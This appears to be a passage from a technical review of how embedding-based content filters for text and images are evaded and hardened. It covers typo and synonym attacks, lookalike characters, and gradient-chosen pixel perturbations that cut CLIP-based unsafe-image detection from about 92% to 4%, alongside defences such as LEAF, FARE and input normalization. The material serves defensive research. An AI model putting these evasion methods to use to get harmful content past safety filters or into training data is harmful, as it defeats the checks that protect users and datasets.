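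For a text filter, the easiest version of this repair would be to paraphrase both the harmful and the harmless training examples, embed the paraphrases and refit the head with the original labels. Adding more examples in their original wording is unlikely to have the same effect. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression on embeddings had an AUROC of 0.80 on the reworded set with 500 examples per class and 0.794 with 2,000. Paraphrased examples should help most with slang, dialect and changes of sentence form, because most of the text stays on the same subject. They would probably help less with persuasion framing, where much of the embedding reflects the argument around the request. None of these studies trained a head on paraphrases using a frozen text encoder, so the size of the gain is unknown.

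## Character and word edits, and a text encoder trained to resist them

An attacker can move a sentence's embedding by changing as little as one letter, because encoders split text into pieces that depend on exact spelling. Fine-tuning the encoder on misspelled text reduces the effect. In the main test of this approach, a single edit could cause the classifier to mislabel 43% of the news items it had sorted correctly, and fine-tuning cut that share to 19%. The test involved no harmful content, so it is only indirect evidence about content filters.

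### How a misspelling reaches the embedding

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, drawn from text in which most words are spelled correctly. If the vocabulary contains "kettle", the encoder receives the word as one token, whose vector it learned from many sentences about kitchens and tea. If someone types "ketle", which isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "ket" and "le", whose vectors come mostly from unrelated words. Replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet can have a similar effect, because the tokenizer compares character codes, not shapes. Inserting an invisible character inside the word can too, and a person still reads "kettle" in all three cases.

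In a toy encoder that averages its token vectors, the first coordinate might track cooking. The three tokens in "Fill the kettle" have the vectors (0.2, 0.1), (0, 0) and (1.0, 0.2), which average to (0.4, 0.1). Misspelling "kettle" as "ketle" splits it into two tokens, "ket" (0.1, 0.3) and "le" (−0.1, 0.1), and the average becomes (0.05, 0.125). A classifier head that labels text as cooking when the first coordinate is at least 0.2 now misses the sentence. Most of the drop comes from losing the vector for "kettle", and the rest comes from averaging over four tokens instead of three.

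Real encoders reduce this effect because their attention layers combine neighbouring pieces and their training text includes common misspellings. "Ket" and "le" after "fill the" may still end up close to "kettle". Some encoders, including CLIP's, use the vector of a final token instead of an average, and that vector depends on how the attention layers combine the pieces. But an attacker can look for the misspellings that the encoder handles worst. A misspelling also matters more in a short text, where one word is a large part of the content.

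### Counting edits

Researchers usually limit character attacks by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Given a text S with the correct label y and a budget of k edits, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(S′), y) over all texts S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k.

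Here f is the classifier, d is the Levenshtein distance and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. For a harmful message and the toy filter from the first section, the solution is the version with the lowest logit. If no text within k edits of S changes the predicted label, the classifier is k-robust at S.

Checking every candidate soon becomes impractical. With an alphabet of 30 characters, a 50-character text has up to 3,131 versions within one edit and up to 10 million within two. Researchers therefore use searches that can miss the worst edit, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound.

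Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) present one such search, Charmer, in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. It makes one edit at a time, choosing the most damaging. They tested it on BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tune for classification. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, one edit changed the verdict on 64% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. With up to ten edits allowed, Charmer changed the verdict on all of them, using 1.5 edits on average. On AG-News, which contains longer news items on four topics, it succeeded on 98.5% and needed 3.7 edits on average. The gap fits the idea that each broken word has less effect in a longer text, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

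Edit distance is easy to count but only a rough guide to meaning. "The brakes are now safe" is one edit away from "The brakes are not safe". A limit of one or two edits can also exclude realistic attacks, since people can often read a message with ten typos and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the limit. Robustness to one or two edits is best seen as a minimum requirement for a filter.

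### Swapping whole words

Earlier work on small edits focused on words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses a classifier's scores to find the words that matter most and replaces them with near-synonyms until the label changes. It cut BERT's accuracy on AG-News from 94.2% to 12.5% by changing 22% of the words, or about nine in an average item of 43. When it picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%, so the damage depends heavily on which words change.

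An attack like this counts as evasion only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Jin and colleagues asked people to classify original and altered texts, and the labels matched for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. In the later *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), however, judges were on average "Not sure" whether TextFooler had preserved the meaning. Tightening the attack's constraints until judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved cut its success rate by at least 71 percentage points on each of three datasets.

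The figure 56.5% often appears in this debate as the share of word-level attacks that change a text's meaning. It comes from a small test, which *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) calls preliminary, of that paper's own attack, not TextFooler. Four annotators marked 100 film-review sentences altered by the attack as positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label 43.5% of the time, and the 56.5% is the remainder. The annotators never compared the two versions, so the figure measures changes of sentiment. The share with some change of meaning may well be higher, because a sentence can change its meaning and stay positive. Still, 43.5% is a poor result for the attack, since random guessing would match half the time. A rival attack, BAE-R, did slightly worse, at 39.75%.

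Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual word swaps, and estimated from those judgments that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the text's meaning. This is a strict test, because each additional swap is another chance to change the meaning. If each of nine swaps independently had a 90% chance of preserving the meaning, all nine would preserve it only 39% of the time. The test is too strict for judging attacks on a content filter, since a harmful request can lose some of its original meaning and still be harmful. But the attacker does need the request to remain harmful, and the synonym swaps in the *GuardrailAgent* test described earlier left very few working jailbreaks.

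Invalid edits also cause trouble in adversarial training, where developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews altered by their own attack. Its accuracy on attacked reviews rose from 6% to 51%, but its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 93% to 80%. If many of the altered reviews had changed sentiment, the training taught BERT the wrong labels for them, which could explain part of the drop.

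Training a classifier to resist one kind of edit does not make it resist the other. When Abad Rocamora, Wu and their colleagues trained BERT on single-character edits, the success rate of those edits fell from 64% to 20%, but that of TextFooler, which swaps words, stayed at 95%. Training on word swaps instead cut TextFooler's rate to 71% but left BERT slightly more vulnerable to character edits.

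### Training an encoder on misspellings

Character edits are less likely than word edits to change the meaning, because readers can usually recover the intended word. For this reason, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) chose character edits in *Robustness in Both Domains* when they developed LEAF, a method for fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder. LEAF adapts a method for CLIP's image encoder, which the next section covers.

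Let f₀ be the original encoder and f the copy in training. For each caption S, LEAF looks for the edited version S′ whose embedding f(S′) lies furthest from f₀(S), then adjusts f to bring the two closer. Over all training captions it minimises the sum of

max ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖², taken over texts S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues set k to 1 and used 80,000 captions. The method needs no labels, because the target is always the original encoder's embedding of the clean text. This target also keeps the new embeddings of ordinary text close to the old ones, so the operator of an embedding-based classifier should be able to fine-tune the encoder once, freeze it again and keep the existing heads. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did something similar with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that contains CLIP's text encoder, by replacing only that encoder.

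The toy filter shows how this helps. Its harmful message had a margin of 0.56. If one edit can move the embedding by 0.8, an attacker may be able to move it across the boundary. If fine-tuning limits the movement to 0.4, no single edit can move it across, whatever the direction. LEAF does not guarantee any such limit, because its search may overlook the worst edit.

The search has to be fast because training repeats it for every caption. LEAF tries 50 random positions, keeps the one where a change moves the embedding furthest, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves it furthest. Every caption needs the same number of trials regardless of length, so a graphics processor can process a whole batch at once. A batch of 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer at its usual strength and 15 seconds for its fastest version. LEAF's search is weaker,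 but in a trial on a smaller CLIP model this barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy on AG-News under one edit was 59.8% after training with LEAF and 60.2% after training with Charmer.

Training on random edits, with no search, gave just over half the benefit of the full search. On the larger model used for the main results, training on one random edit per caption raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for the full search.

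LEAF also restricts which edits it trains on. A single edit can turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop", and an encoder that learns to ignore such edits will confuse the two words. LEAF therefore accepts an edit only if the new text contains fewer English words than the old one, so that the edit breaks a word instead of making another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped this rule, accuracy under attack on AG-News rose from 63.2% to 66.3%. But training without the rule lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming objects in ordinary photographs, which depends on the text embeddings of the object names, from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6%. Measurements on ten object names showed that unrestricted training had pulled their embeddings closer together.

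A content filter would face the same risk. If fine-tuning moves the embedding of a dangerous word towards that of an innocent word with nearly the same spelling, the head is less able to separate them. The rule reduces this risk, but the resulting encoder was not trained on edits that produce a different real word.

### Results on news topics and reviews

The main test used AG-News. CLIP was not built to sort news, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues represented each of the four topics by a picture and assigned each news item to the picture whose embedding was closest to its own. They then attacked each item with Charmer, allowing one edit.

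| Test | Original text encoder, no edit | Original, one edit | LEAF, no edit | LEAF, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, hardened image encoder | 78.7% | 44.5% | 78.0% | 63.2% |
| AG-News, ordinary image encoder | 74.4% | 44.7% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| AG-News, topics as text | 54.8% | 17.9% | 53.5% | 34.7% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 71.2% | 6.8% | 71.9% | 23.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 61.6% | 13.7% | 61.4% | 31.0% |
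| Yelp business reviews | 80.9% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 43.8% |

The first row gives the main result. Both of its models have an image encoder trained to resist attacks, so the comparison isolates the text encoder. The second row shows a slightly smaller gain with CLIP's ordinary image encoder. In the review tests, only the LEAF model has the attack-resistant image encoder, so a small part of the difference may come from the pictures that stand for "positive" and "negative".

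LEAF hardly affects accuracy on unedited text, and it improves accuracy under attack in every row. The LEAF encoder was trained on single edits, but in tests on AG-News with up to five edits, it had the highest accuracy for every number of edits. The undefended encoders' accuracy was close to zero with four or five edits.

A news topic classifier is easier to protect against edits than a harm classifier. A news item about a football match usually contains several words that point to sport, so altering one leaves the others intact. A harmful request may depend on one or two words, with the rest ordinary. The review tests are probably a better guide to harm detection, since they have two classes and a few words often determine which one is right. On those tests, the LEAF encoder still misclassifies most texts after a single edit.

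However, this way of classifying may make CLIP look weaker than it would be in a real filter. The tests used no trained head, and accuracy of 61% to 82% on unedited reviews suggests that many texts lie close to a boundary. A trained head would probably leave wider margins, so the same movement of the embedding would change fewer classifications. The tests on AG-News and reviews also let the attack create new English words, so some results counted as errors may be correct classifications of a text whose meaning had changed.

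It therefore helps to look at the embeddings themselves, without a head or label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with an attack that needs only the encoder. It edits captions to move their embeddings as far as possible, this time without allowing new English words. The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

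| Edits | Original encoder | LEAF encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

A similarity of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees, and 0.87 to about 30 degrees. In the first section, the toy message with a normalised embedding had to rotate by 50 degrees to reach the boundary. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and most rotations do not lead towards the boundary, so an attacker would usually need a larger one. Still, a single typo moves the original encoder's embedding a great deal. With LEAF, an attacker needs roughly two more edits to move the embedding as far, since its similarity after three edits is slightly higher than the original encoder's after one.

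Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested image search, because some developers use CLIP to find and remove unsafe pictures. After two edits to the query, the share of searches in which the original model ranked the right picture first fell from 49% to 31%. For the LEAF model, it fell from 49% to 40%. But in a picture filter, the operator writes the query, so an attacker can't misspell it. The result is more relevant to prompt filters, where the attacker writes the text that CLIP embeds.

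None of these tests included word swaps, and the earlier experiment with BERT suggests that training an encoder on typos would help little against them. The general-purpose sentence encoders behind most text filters also differ from CLIP's text encoder, which learned from short captions. The same objective would work for them in principle, but LEAF reports results only for CLIP.

### Detectors trained on disguised text

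A detector can also be trained to recognise disguised text. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, fine-tuned three small transformers to sort text into four classes: clean sentences, sentences with an instruction added at the start, sentences with one added at the end, and obfuscated sentences. The obfuscated sentences combined fragments of instructions with lookalike letters, invisible characters and stray punctuation or emoji. Each class had 10,000 examples, all made from templates. The models reached 99.3% to 99.4% accuracy.

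Mashaido and Das conclude that these detectors are fragile even where their predictions are correct. They measured distances between the embeddings of one model, DistilBERT. A clean text and an obfuscated one were 24.3 apart on average, but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart. They call this "latent embedding collapse".

The distances show that some obfuscated texts, roughly 4%, lie among the clean ones. This estimate assumes that those texts are about 1.7 from the clean texts, since two clean texts are 1.71 apart on average, and that the rest are about 25 away, the usual distance between the other classes. A 4% share would then match both the average distance between obfuscated and clean texts, 24.3, and its standard deviation of 4.5. It would also roughly reproduce the average distance between two obfuscated texts, 3.3, and its unusually large spread of 6.2.

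Mashaido and Das do not report errors by class, so it is unclear whether DistilBERT classified that 4% correctly. Its overall error rate was 0.7%. If all the errors were on obfuscated texts, it would have misclassified 2.8% of them, enough to account for most of those in the clean cluster. In that case, the distances would only show where the detector's ordinary mistakes lie. Some of these texts may also be nearly clean, since the program that made them applied each kind of disguise at random and could have left a few almost untouched.

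If the detector did classify both texts in the closest pair correctly, the boundary must pass between them. At least one text would then be within 0.51 of the boundary, half the distance between the two, which is tiny when the classes are about 25 apart. That would be a weakness, but it would affect very few texts. The smallest distance among millions of pairs is a poor measure of a detector's overall robustness because it depends on a single pair and can only fall as the dataset grows.

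The test's design gives better reasons to doubt the 99% figure. The detectors were trained on obfuscated text from the same program that produced the test examples, so the test covers only kinds of disguise that were in the training data. All the clean sentences came from templates, and a detector could do well by treating any odd character as a sign of obfuscation. Such a detector might flag harmless messages containing emoji or Russian words on a real service. Mashaido and Das also did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector.

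Mashaido and Das's study provides even less evidence about frozen encoders, because the clusters they measured exist only after fine-tuning has pulled the classes apart. A head on a frozen encoder can use only the encoder's existing representation of disguised text, and most encoders have had little training on lookalike letters or invisible characters.

### Cleaning the text first

A defense that takes less work is to undo the disguise before the text reaches the encoder, since the operator doesn't have to retrain anything. A program first converts the text into a standard form. If it gives the same output for the original and disguised versions, the encoder receives identical input and returns an identical embedding, so the disguise has no effect, regardless of the encoder, the head or the margin.

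Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, defines several normalization forms. The compatibility forms turn full-width letters, joined letters and many decorative variants into ordinary ones. They do not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because the two belong to different alphabets, and they leave some invisible characters in place. An operator also needs a table of lookalike letters and a list of invisible characters to delete.

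Both additions can damage legitimate text. Replacing every Cyrillic lookalike would garble Russian, so a sensible rule would act only on words that mix alphabets. Removing invisible characters can change how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts, and can split compound emoji. The operator can limit the damage by giving the cleaned text only to the filter, but an instruction removed by the cleaning may then still reach the language model. Sending the cleaned text to both prevents this, but sometimes alters what users wrote.

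None of this helps with ordinary typos, since "ketle" contains only standard letters. An operator can catch those by putting a spelling corrector in front of the encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two published defences of this kind against Charmer on SST-2. One corrects typos, and the other groups similarly spelled words and passes only the group to the classifier, so a word and its misspellings look the same.

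| Defence | Accuracy, no edits | Attack success, restricted edits | Attack success, free edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Typo corrector | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Word groups | 83.9% | 1.0% | 100% |

The restricted attack followed five rules from the papers that introduced these defences. It could edit each word only once, could not change a word's first or last letter, had to leave very short words alone, and could change only lowercase English letters. Under these rules, the attack succeeded against the word groups only 0.96% of the time, though the word groups caused the classifier to mislabel about one unedited sentence in six. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped only the lowercase rule, the attack's success rate rose to 98.09%.

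Character cleaning might recover some of that loss by removing unusual symbols before the corrector runs, although this experiment did not combine the two. Dropping only the rule that protects the first letter also raised the success rate, to 89%, and cleaning would help less there because the edits use only ordinary letters. Correctors also miss edits that produce a real word, such as "bear" becoming "beer", unless they use context, and a corrector that uses context is itself a model that an attacker can try to fool.

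Despite these gaps, character cleaning is worth doing because it has little downside and removes some disguises completely. Spelling repair is harder to justify on its own. It lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 4 to 8 percentage points in this test, whereas LEAF lowered it by about one point or less on news and reviews. The two sets of experiments used different models and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that an operator who can retrain the encoder should focus on retraining.

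## Image filters built on CLIP: perturbing the encoder and hardening it

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, and the effects add up in the embedding. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that such changes cut the share of unsafe images caught by a CLIP-based filter from 91.6% to 4.2%. With an encoder trained to resist them, the filter still caught 75.0%. This training takes little compute, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it protects mainly against small changes to pixel values.

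### Two kinds of filter

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures to place each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can therefore classify pictures without a trained classification head. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a developer embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

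Some filters use the same kind of comparison to detect unsafe content. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out from public code how Stable Diffusion's filter works. The filter compares each new image with 17 fixed embeddings of unsafe concepts and discards the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. A filter can also store the embeddings of labelled images and give each new image the label of its nearest neighbour. To cover a new kind of unsafe content, the operator only has to store more embeddings.

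Other filters put a trained head on the embedding. The best-known example is the *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) from LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge collections of links to captioned images. The detector takes an embedding of 768 numbers from a large CLIP model and returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 ("not safe for work", which here means sexual content). The layer sizes in the version distributed by Nvidia add up to about 214,000 parameters, compared with roughly 300 million in the image encoder. LAION first trained a complete image classifier for this task, then switched to the small network on CLIP embeddings, according to *LAION-5B* (2022).

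*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) notes that LAION reported 96.1% accuracy for its detector on 3,000 hand-labelled images. LAION later used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the total, from a revised release of its largest dataset. Nvidia's *NSFW Filter* offers the same detector to developers cleaning their own training data. Someone who can evade it could therefore slip unsafe images into other models' training data.

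### Why tiny changes are enough

With a logistic regression head, an image x has the logit w·φ(x) + b, where φ is the encoder. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the pixel values, the embedding becomes approximately

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ.

Here J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each embedding coordinate changes with each pixel value. The logit therefore shifts by about wᵀJδ.

The product Jᵀw contains one number gᵢ for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the logit changes with that value. The total shift is the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, each product is at most ε|gᵢ| in size. The attacker reaches this maximum by changing every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of gᵢ. The largest possible shift is then

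ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖Jᵀw‖₁.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A common limit is ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3% of the brightness range. If the average size of gᵢ is 0.001, the attacker can shift the logit by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. An image with a logit of 2.8, the same as the harmful message in the first section, would drop to −1.9, and its score would fall from 0.94 to 0.13.

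Random noise of the same strength would barely change the logit, because most of its effects cancel out. If every gᵢ had a size of 0.001 and every value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the logit would typically shift by only about 0.012. The attack works because the attacker uses the gradient to choose which way to move each value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for linear models and proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The calculation is exact for logistic regression applied directly to pixels. When they attacked such a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though with a much larger limit of a quarter of the brightness range. The formula is only approximate when there is an encoder between the pixels and the classifier,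 because J changes with the image. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

The same reasoning applies to both kinds of filter. If the head has several layers, the attacker uses the gradient of the whole head instead of w. For a similarity filter, the attacker uses a direction towards or away from a stored embedding. An attacker who has only the encoder can't calculate w, but can choose a plausible direction, such as towards the embeddings of harmless pictures.

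Text doesn't allow such a direct step. An attacker can calculate a gradient for each token's vector, but a slightly shifted vector usually belongs to no token in the vocabulary. Even the smallest edit replaces at least one token with another, whose vector may be so far away that the first-order estimate is unreliable, so the attacks in the previous section had to try out edited texts. There are also far fewer small edits to a text than small changes to an image, where each of the 150,528 values can take up to 17 levels within the limit of 8/255.

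"Imperceptible" is a slight exaggeration at this limit. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, but says that a viewer who looks closely could notice changes of 4/255. Someone trying to get an unsafe image past a filter doesn't need invisible changes, because faint noise leaves the content just as harmful.

### The unsafe-image test

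Croce and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour filter from 1,500 stored images, 500 each of neutral, pornographic and suggestive content. The suggestive images formed a buffer class for cases where the filter was unsure. The researchers tested the filter on other images from the safe and unsafe classes, with and without an attack limited to 8/255. The attacker had the encoder but not the stored images, as in the gray-box setting from the first section. To make an unsafe image look safe, the attack moved its embedding towards those of a few safe images outside the filter's store.

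The comparison included DreamSim, which combines three encoders tuned to match human judgments of similarity, and two earlier attempts at attack-resistant similarity measures, R-LPIPS and LipSim. It also included two versions of the CLIP encoder hardened with different training methods, TeCoA and FARE. The table shows the share of images each filter classified correctly.

| Encoder | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
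|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 69.2% | 35.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

The standard encoders were the most accurate on unaltered images but nearly useless on attacked ones. R-LPIPS and LipSim did slightly better under attack, but they missed more than a third of unaltered unsafe images. The FARE encoder matched ordinary CLIP on unaltered images and caught three quarters of the attacked ones. It put another 6.4% of attacked images in the buffer class, so an operator who sent those to a human reviewer would let only 18.6% through.

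Hardening gave less protection against attacks in the other direction, which try to make safe images look unsafe. The FARE filter classified only about half of those images as safe. False alarms are less dangerous than missed unsafe images, and some people may want them. *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes altering one's own photographs in this way so that commercial image editors refuse to manipulate them.

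Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's detector using only its encoder. They left out the buffer class to make the results comparable.

| Detector | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's head on CLIP | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, CLIP with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
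| LAION's detector and FARE together | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

LAION's head did better under attack than nearest-neighbour search with ordinary CLIP, but this is weak evidence that trained heads are more robust. The two detectors use different CLIP models, and the attack maximises similarity to safe images. A nearest-neighbour filter measures that similarity directly, but it only roughly predicts the head's score. When Croce and colleagues gave the attacker access to the head as well, the detector caught none of the unsafe images.

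The last row is for a filter that flags an image if either detector does. It caught 91.0% of attacked unsafe images, but its false-alarm rate on unaltered images was 10.4%, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. In a dataset of 5 billion mostly safe images, it would discard about 500 million safe ones. Croce and colleagues consider such a loss acceptable when the aim is to keep unsafe images out of an important dataset. It would probably be unacceptable on a social platform, where the filter would wrongly block about a tenth of users' pictures.

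A second test used pictures of guns as the unsafe class. Attacks cut the share that ordinary CLIP caught from 99.1% to 9.9%, while the FARE encoder's share fell only from 98.0% to 92.4%. This result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the guns came from the training images of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and the FARE encoder was trained to resist attacks on that same collection.

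Since a stronger attack could lower these figures, Croce and colleagues checked their method on a separate similarity-judging task. Robust accuracy there stayed at 74.3% whether the attack took 50 steps or 1,000, and a gradient-free attack found no further errors. With large enough changes, accuracy fell to zero, as it should if the attack works. These checks make it unlikely that the hardened encoders merely hide their gradients, although the researchers didn't run them on the unsafe-image test.

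### Hardening with and without labels

For images, adversarial training searches for the small pixel changes that cause the largest error, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. An early version that Goodfellow and colleagues tried on handwritten digits cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same strength left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because such noise rarely changes the pixels in a way that increases the model's error.

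Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied this idea to CLIP. Their method, TeCoA, uses labelled images and a fixed list of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. Let fₖ be the cosine similarity between the altered image and the phrase for class k, and let y be the correct class. For each image, TeCoA minimises

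max −log(exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)), taken over changes δ of at most ε per pixel value.

The loss is small when even the worst altered image is much closer to the correct phrase than to the others. In the original tests, the method raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 percentage points across 16 datasets.

TeCoA has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to keep an existing filter. It trains the encoder only to separate the classes on its list, usually the 1,000 from ImageNet, and can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also trains on a narrow kind of example, because *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that attacks prepared against one fixed phrase often fail when the wording changes.

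Second, cosine similarity does not depend on an embedding's length, so TeCoA may change lengths arbitrarily. If training halved the toy embedding (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3), its cosine similarities would stay the same, but the toy head's logit would fall from 2.8 to 0.4. Filters that scale every embedding to length 1, as Nvidia's version of the LAION detector does, avoid this problem but still have the first one.

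Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE, the image method that LEAF later adapted to text, to avoid both drawbacks. With φ₀ as the original encoder and φ as the copy in training, it minimises

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², taken over the same changes δ.

As with LEAF, the new encoder learns to match the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered input, so training needs no labels and existing heads can stay in use. Two passes over ImageNet are enough and take about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

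A trained head's classification doesn't change as long as the embedding moves by less than the margin. Keeping the movement small also helps similarity filters. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an embedding of length L moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any fixed text embedding changes by at most 2d/L. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, its similarity changes by at most 0.2. But FARE, like LEAF, doesn't guarantee a limit on how far any particular input's embedding moves.

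The difference between the methods is clearest when the unsafe-image test uses another CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The original encoder recognised 92.6% of unaltered unsafe images, compared with 94.8% after FARE and only 32.2% after TeCoA. ImageNet has no class for pornography, so TeCoA's training did not require the encoder to preserve the features that identify it.

Chat models that read images provide the best evidence that other components can stay unchanged. LLaVA, for example, passes the output of a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder with versions hardened at 2/255. LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE and to 61.6 with TeCoA. They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact false message, using perturbations limited to 2/255. The attack succeeded on every image with the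 original encoder and on none with a hardened one.

A content head should tolerate the swap at least as well as a captioning model does, since it needs much less detail from the embedding. Croce and colleagues ran LAION's head only on its original encoder, alongside the FARE filter, so they didn't test this. An operator who makes the swap should measure the false-alarm rate again and reset the threshold, because when many harmless images score just below the threshold, even a small shift in the embeddings can cause more false alarms.

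### What hardening costs

Schlarmann and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They trained each kind of encoder with a limit of 2/255 and again with 4/255.

| Encoder (training limit) | ImageNet, no attack | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
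| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA improved accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, but lost 13 to 19 points elsewhere. FARE lost 6 points on ordinary images with the smaller training limit and 12 with the larger. But doubling the limit raised FARE's accuracy on images attacked at 4/255 by 12 points.

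The loss varies widely between the datasets in these averages. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a set of everyday animals and vehicles, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The loss tends to be worse for images unlike those in ImageNet and for fine distinctions, such as between car models. An operator therefore has to test the hardened encoder on a filter's own categories to learn how much accuracy that filter would lose.

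*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method that keeps more accuracy than FARE on unaltered images in nearly all the paper's test sets, so some of the accuracy lost to hardening is avoidable.

Hardening can also make an encoder better at matching human judgments of image similarity. Croce and colleagues tested this on NIGHTS, a collection in which people had judged which of two images looked more like a third. The CLIP encoder from the main unsafe-image test matched people's judgments 87.2% of the time before hardening, 90.6% after hardening with FARE, and 92.3% after hardening with TeCoA. On BAPPS, a similar collection of small distorted image patches, the match rate rose from 68.2% to about 74% with either method. Every CLIP model they tested improved on both collections.

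They suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny pixel changes can alter, such as fine texture, and leaves features closer to what people notice, such as shape. This is plausible but untested, and the benefit may not carry over to filters. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP scored 95.4% and the FARE version 95.3%. In the unsafe-image test, FARE gained only 0.6 points. On a search task with photographs of Paris landmarks, where the encoder has to tell similar buildings apart, FARE lowered average precision from 74.6% to 64.1%.

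A filter that separates broad categories may therefore lose little accuracy from hardening, as long as its images aren't too unusual. A filter that has to tell a toy gun from a real one is more likely to become less accurate.

### Changes outside the training limit

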